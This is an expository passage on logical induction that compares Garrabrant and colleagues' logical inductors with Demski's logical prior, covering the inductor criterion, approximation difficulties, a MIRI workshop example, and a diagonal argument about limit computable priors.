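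The criterion doesn't guarantee anything about a particular day. We could set every price to zero on day 23, or for the first billion days, and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from finitely many bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, doesn't choose what to think about, and has poor bounds on how quickly its prices become accurate. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

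### Comparison with Demski's logical prior

Demski's 2012 prior, which builds random theories one sentence at a time, also gives probabilities to sentences. Demski gives two reasons for not simply encoding sentences as bits and using M. First, M has no information that the bits represent sentences, so after conditioning on A it would still give some probability to "not A". Second, M's programs have to print their bits in order, while the consequences of a theory appear in whatever order someone finds the proofs.

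A logical prior is also harder to approximate than M. Estimates of M only rise, but *Prior over assertions* points out that estimates of a logical prior must sometimes fall, because a theory that was given weight can turn out to contradict itself.

In the limit, both Demski's prior and a logical inductor obey the laws of probability and agree with every proof. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) notes that this requirement is weak, because an approximation could satisfy it while giving absurd probabilities to every sentence that still lacks a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main advantage of a logical inductor is that its probabilities become reasonable before proofs are found.

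*Results from MIRI's December Workshop* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose we learn that a property Q holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100. Let n be the last 100 digits of the whole-number part of 7^(7^(7^7)) · π. Nobody can calculate n, so the natural probability for "Q holds for n" is 0.9, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5. The 90% figure constrains the average over all the numbers, but n has a very short description, so a random theory is likely to draw a sentence about n directly. It is about as likely to draw "Q doesn't hold for n" as "Q holds for n".

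A logical inductor would learn the 90% rate from a long sequence of similar cases, provided PA can eventually prove or disprove each one and no trader can find a further pattern. This guarantee doesn't cover a single case such as n.

Garrabrant also described a later version of Demski's prior, which draws random Turing machines instead of random sentences. It was meant to predict ordinary data as well as Solomonoff induction does. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that it doesn't, although the argument is a sketch with an admitted gap at the end. The dominance theorem shows that logical inductors do predict as well as Solomonoff induction in the limit.

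Neither approach can reach probability 1 for every true general statement by collecting instances. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no limit computable prior that obeys the laws of probability can do this. Suppose one could. If a program p never stops, PA proves "p hasn't stopped after k steps" for every k, so the prior would give "p never stops" a probability of 1. It would then give probability 1 to every answer of a halting box, and so to the output of every program that uses one and finishes. But a program with a halting box can calculate any limit computable probability to within 1/4. Such a program could calculate the prior's probability that the program outputs 1, then output 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The prior would then give its actual output a probability below 1, which is a contradiction.
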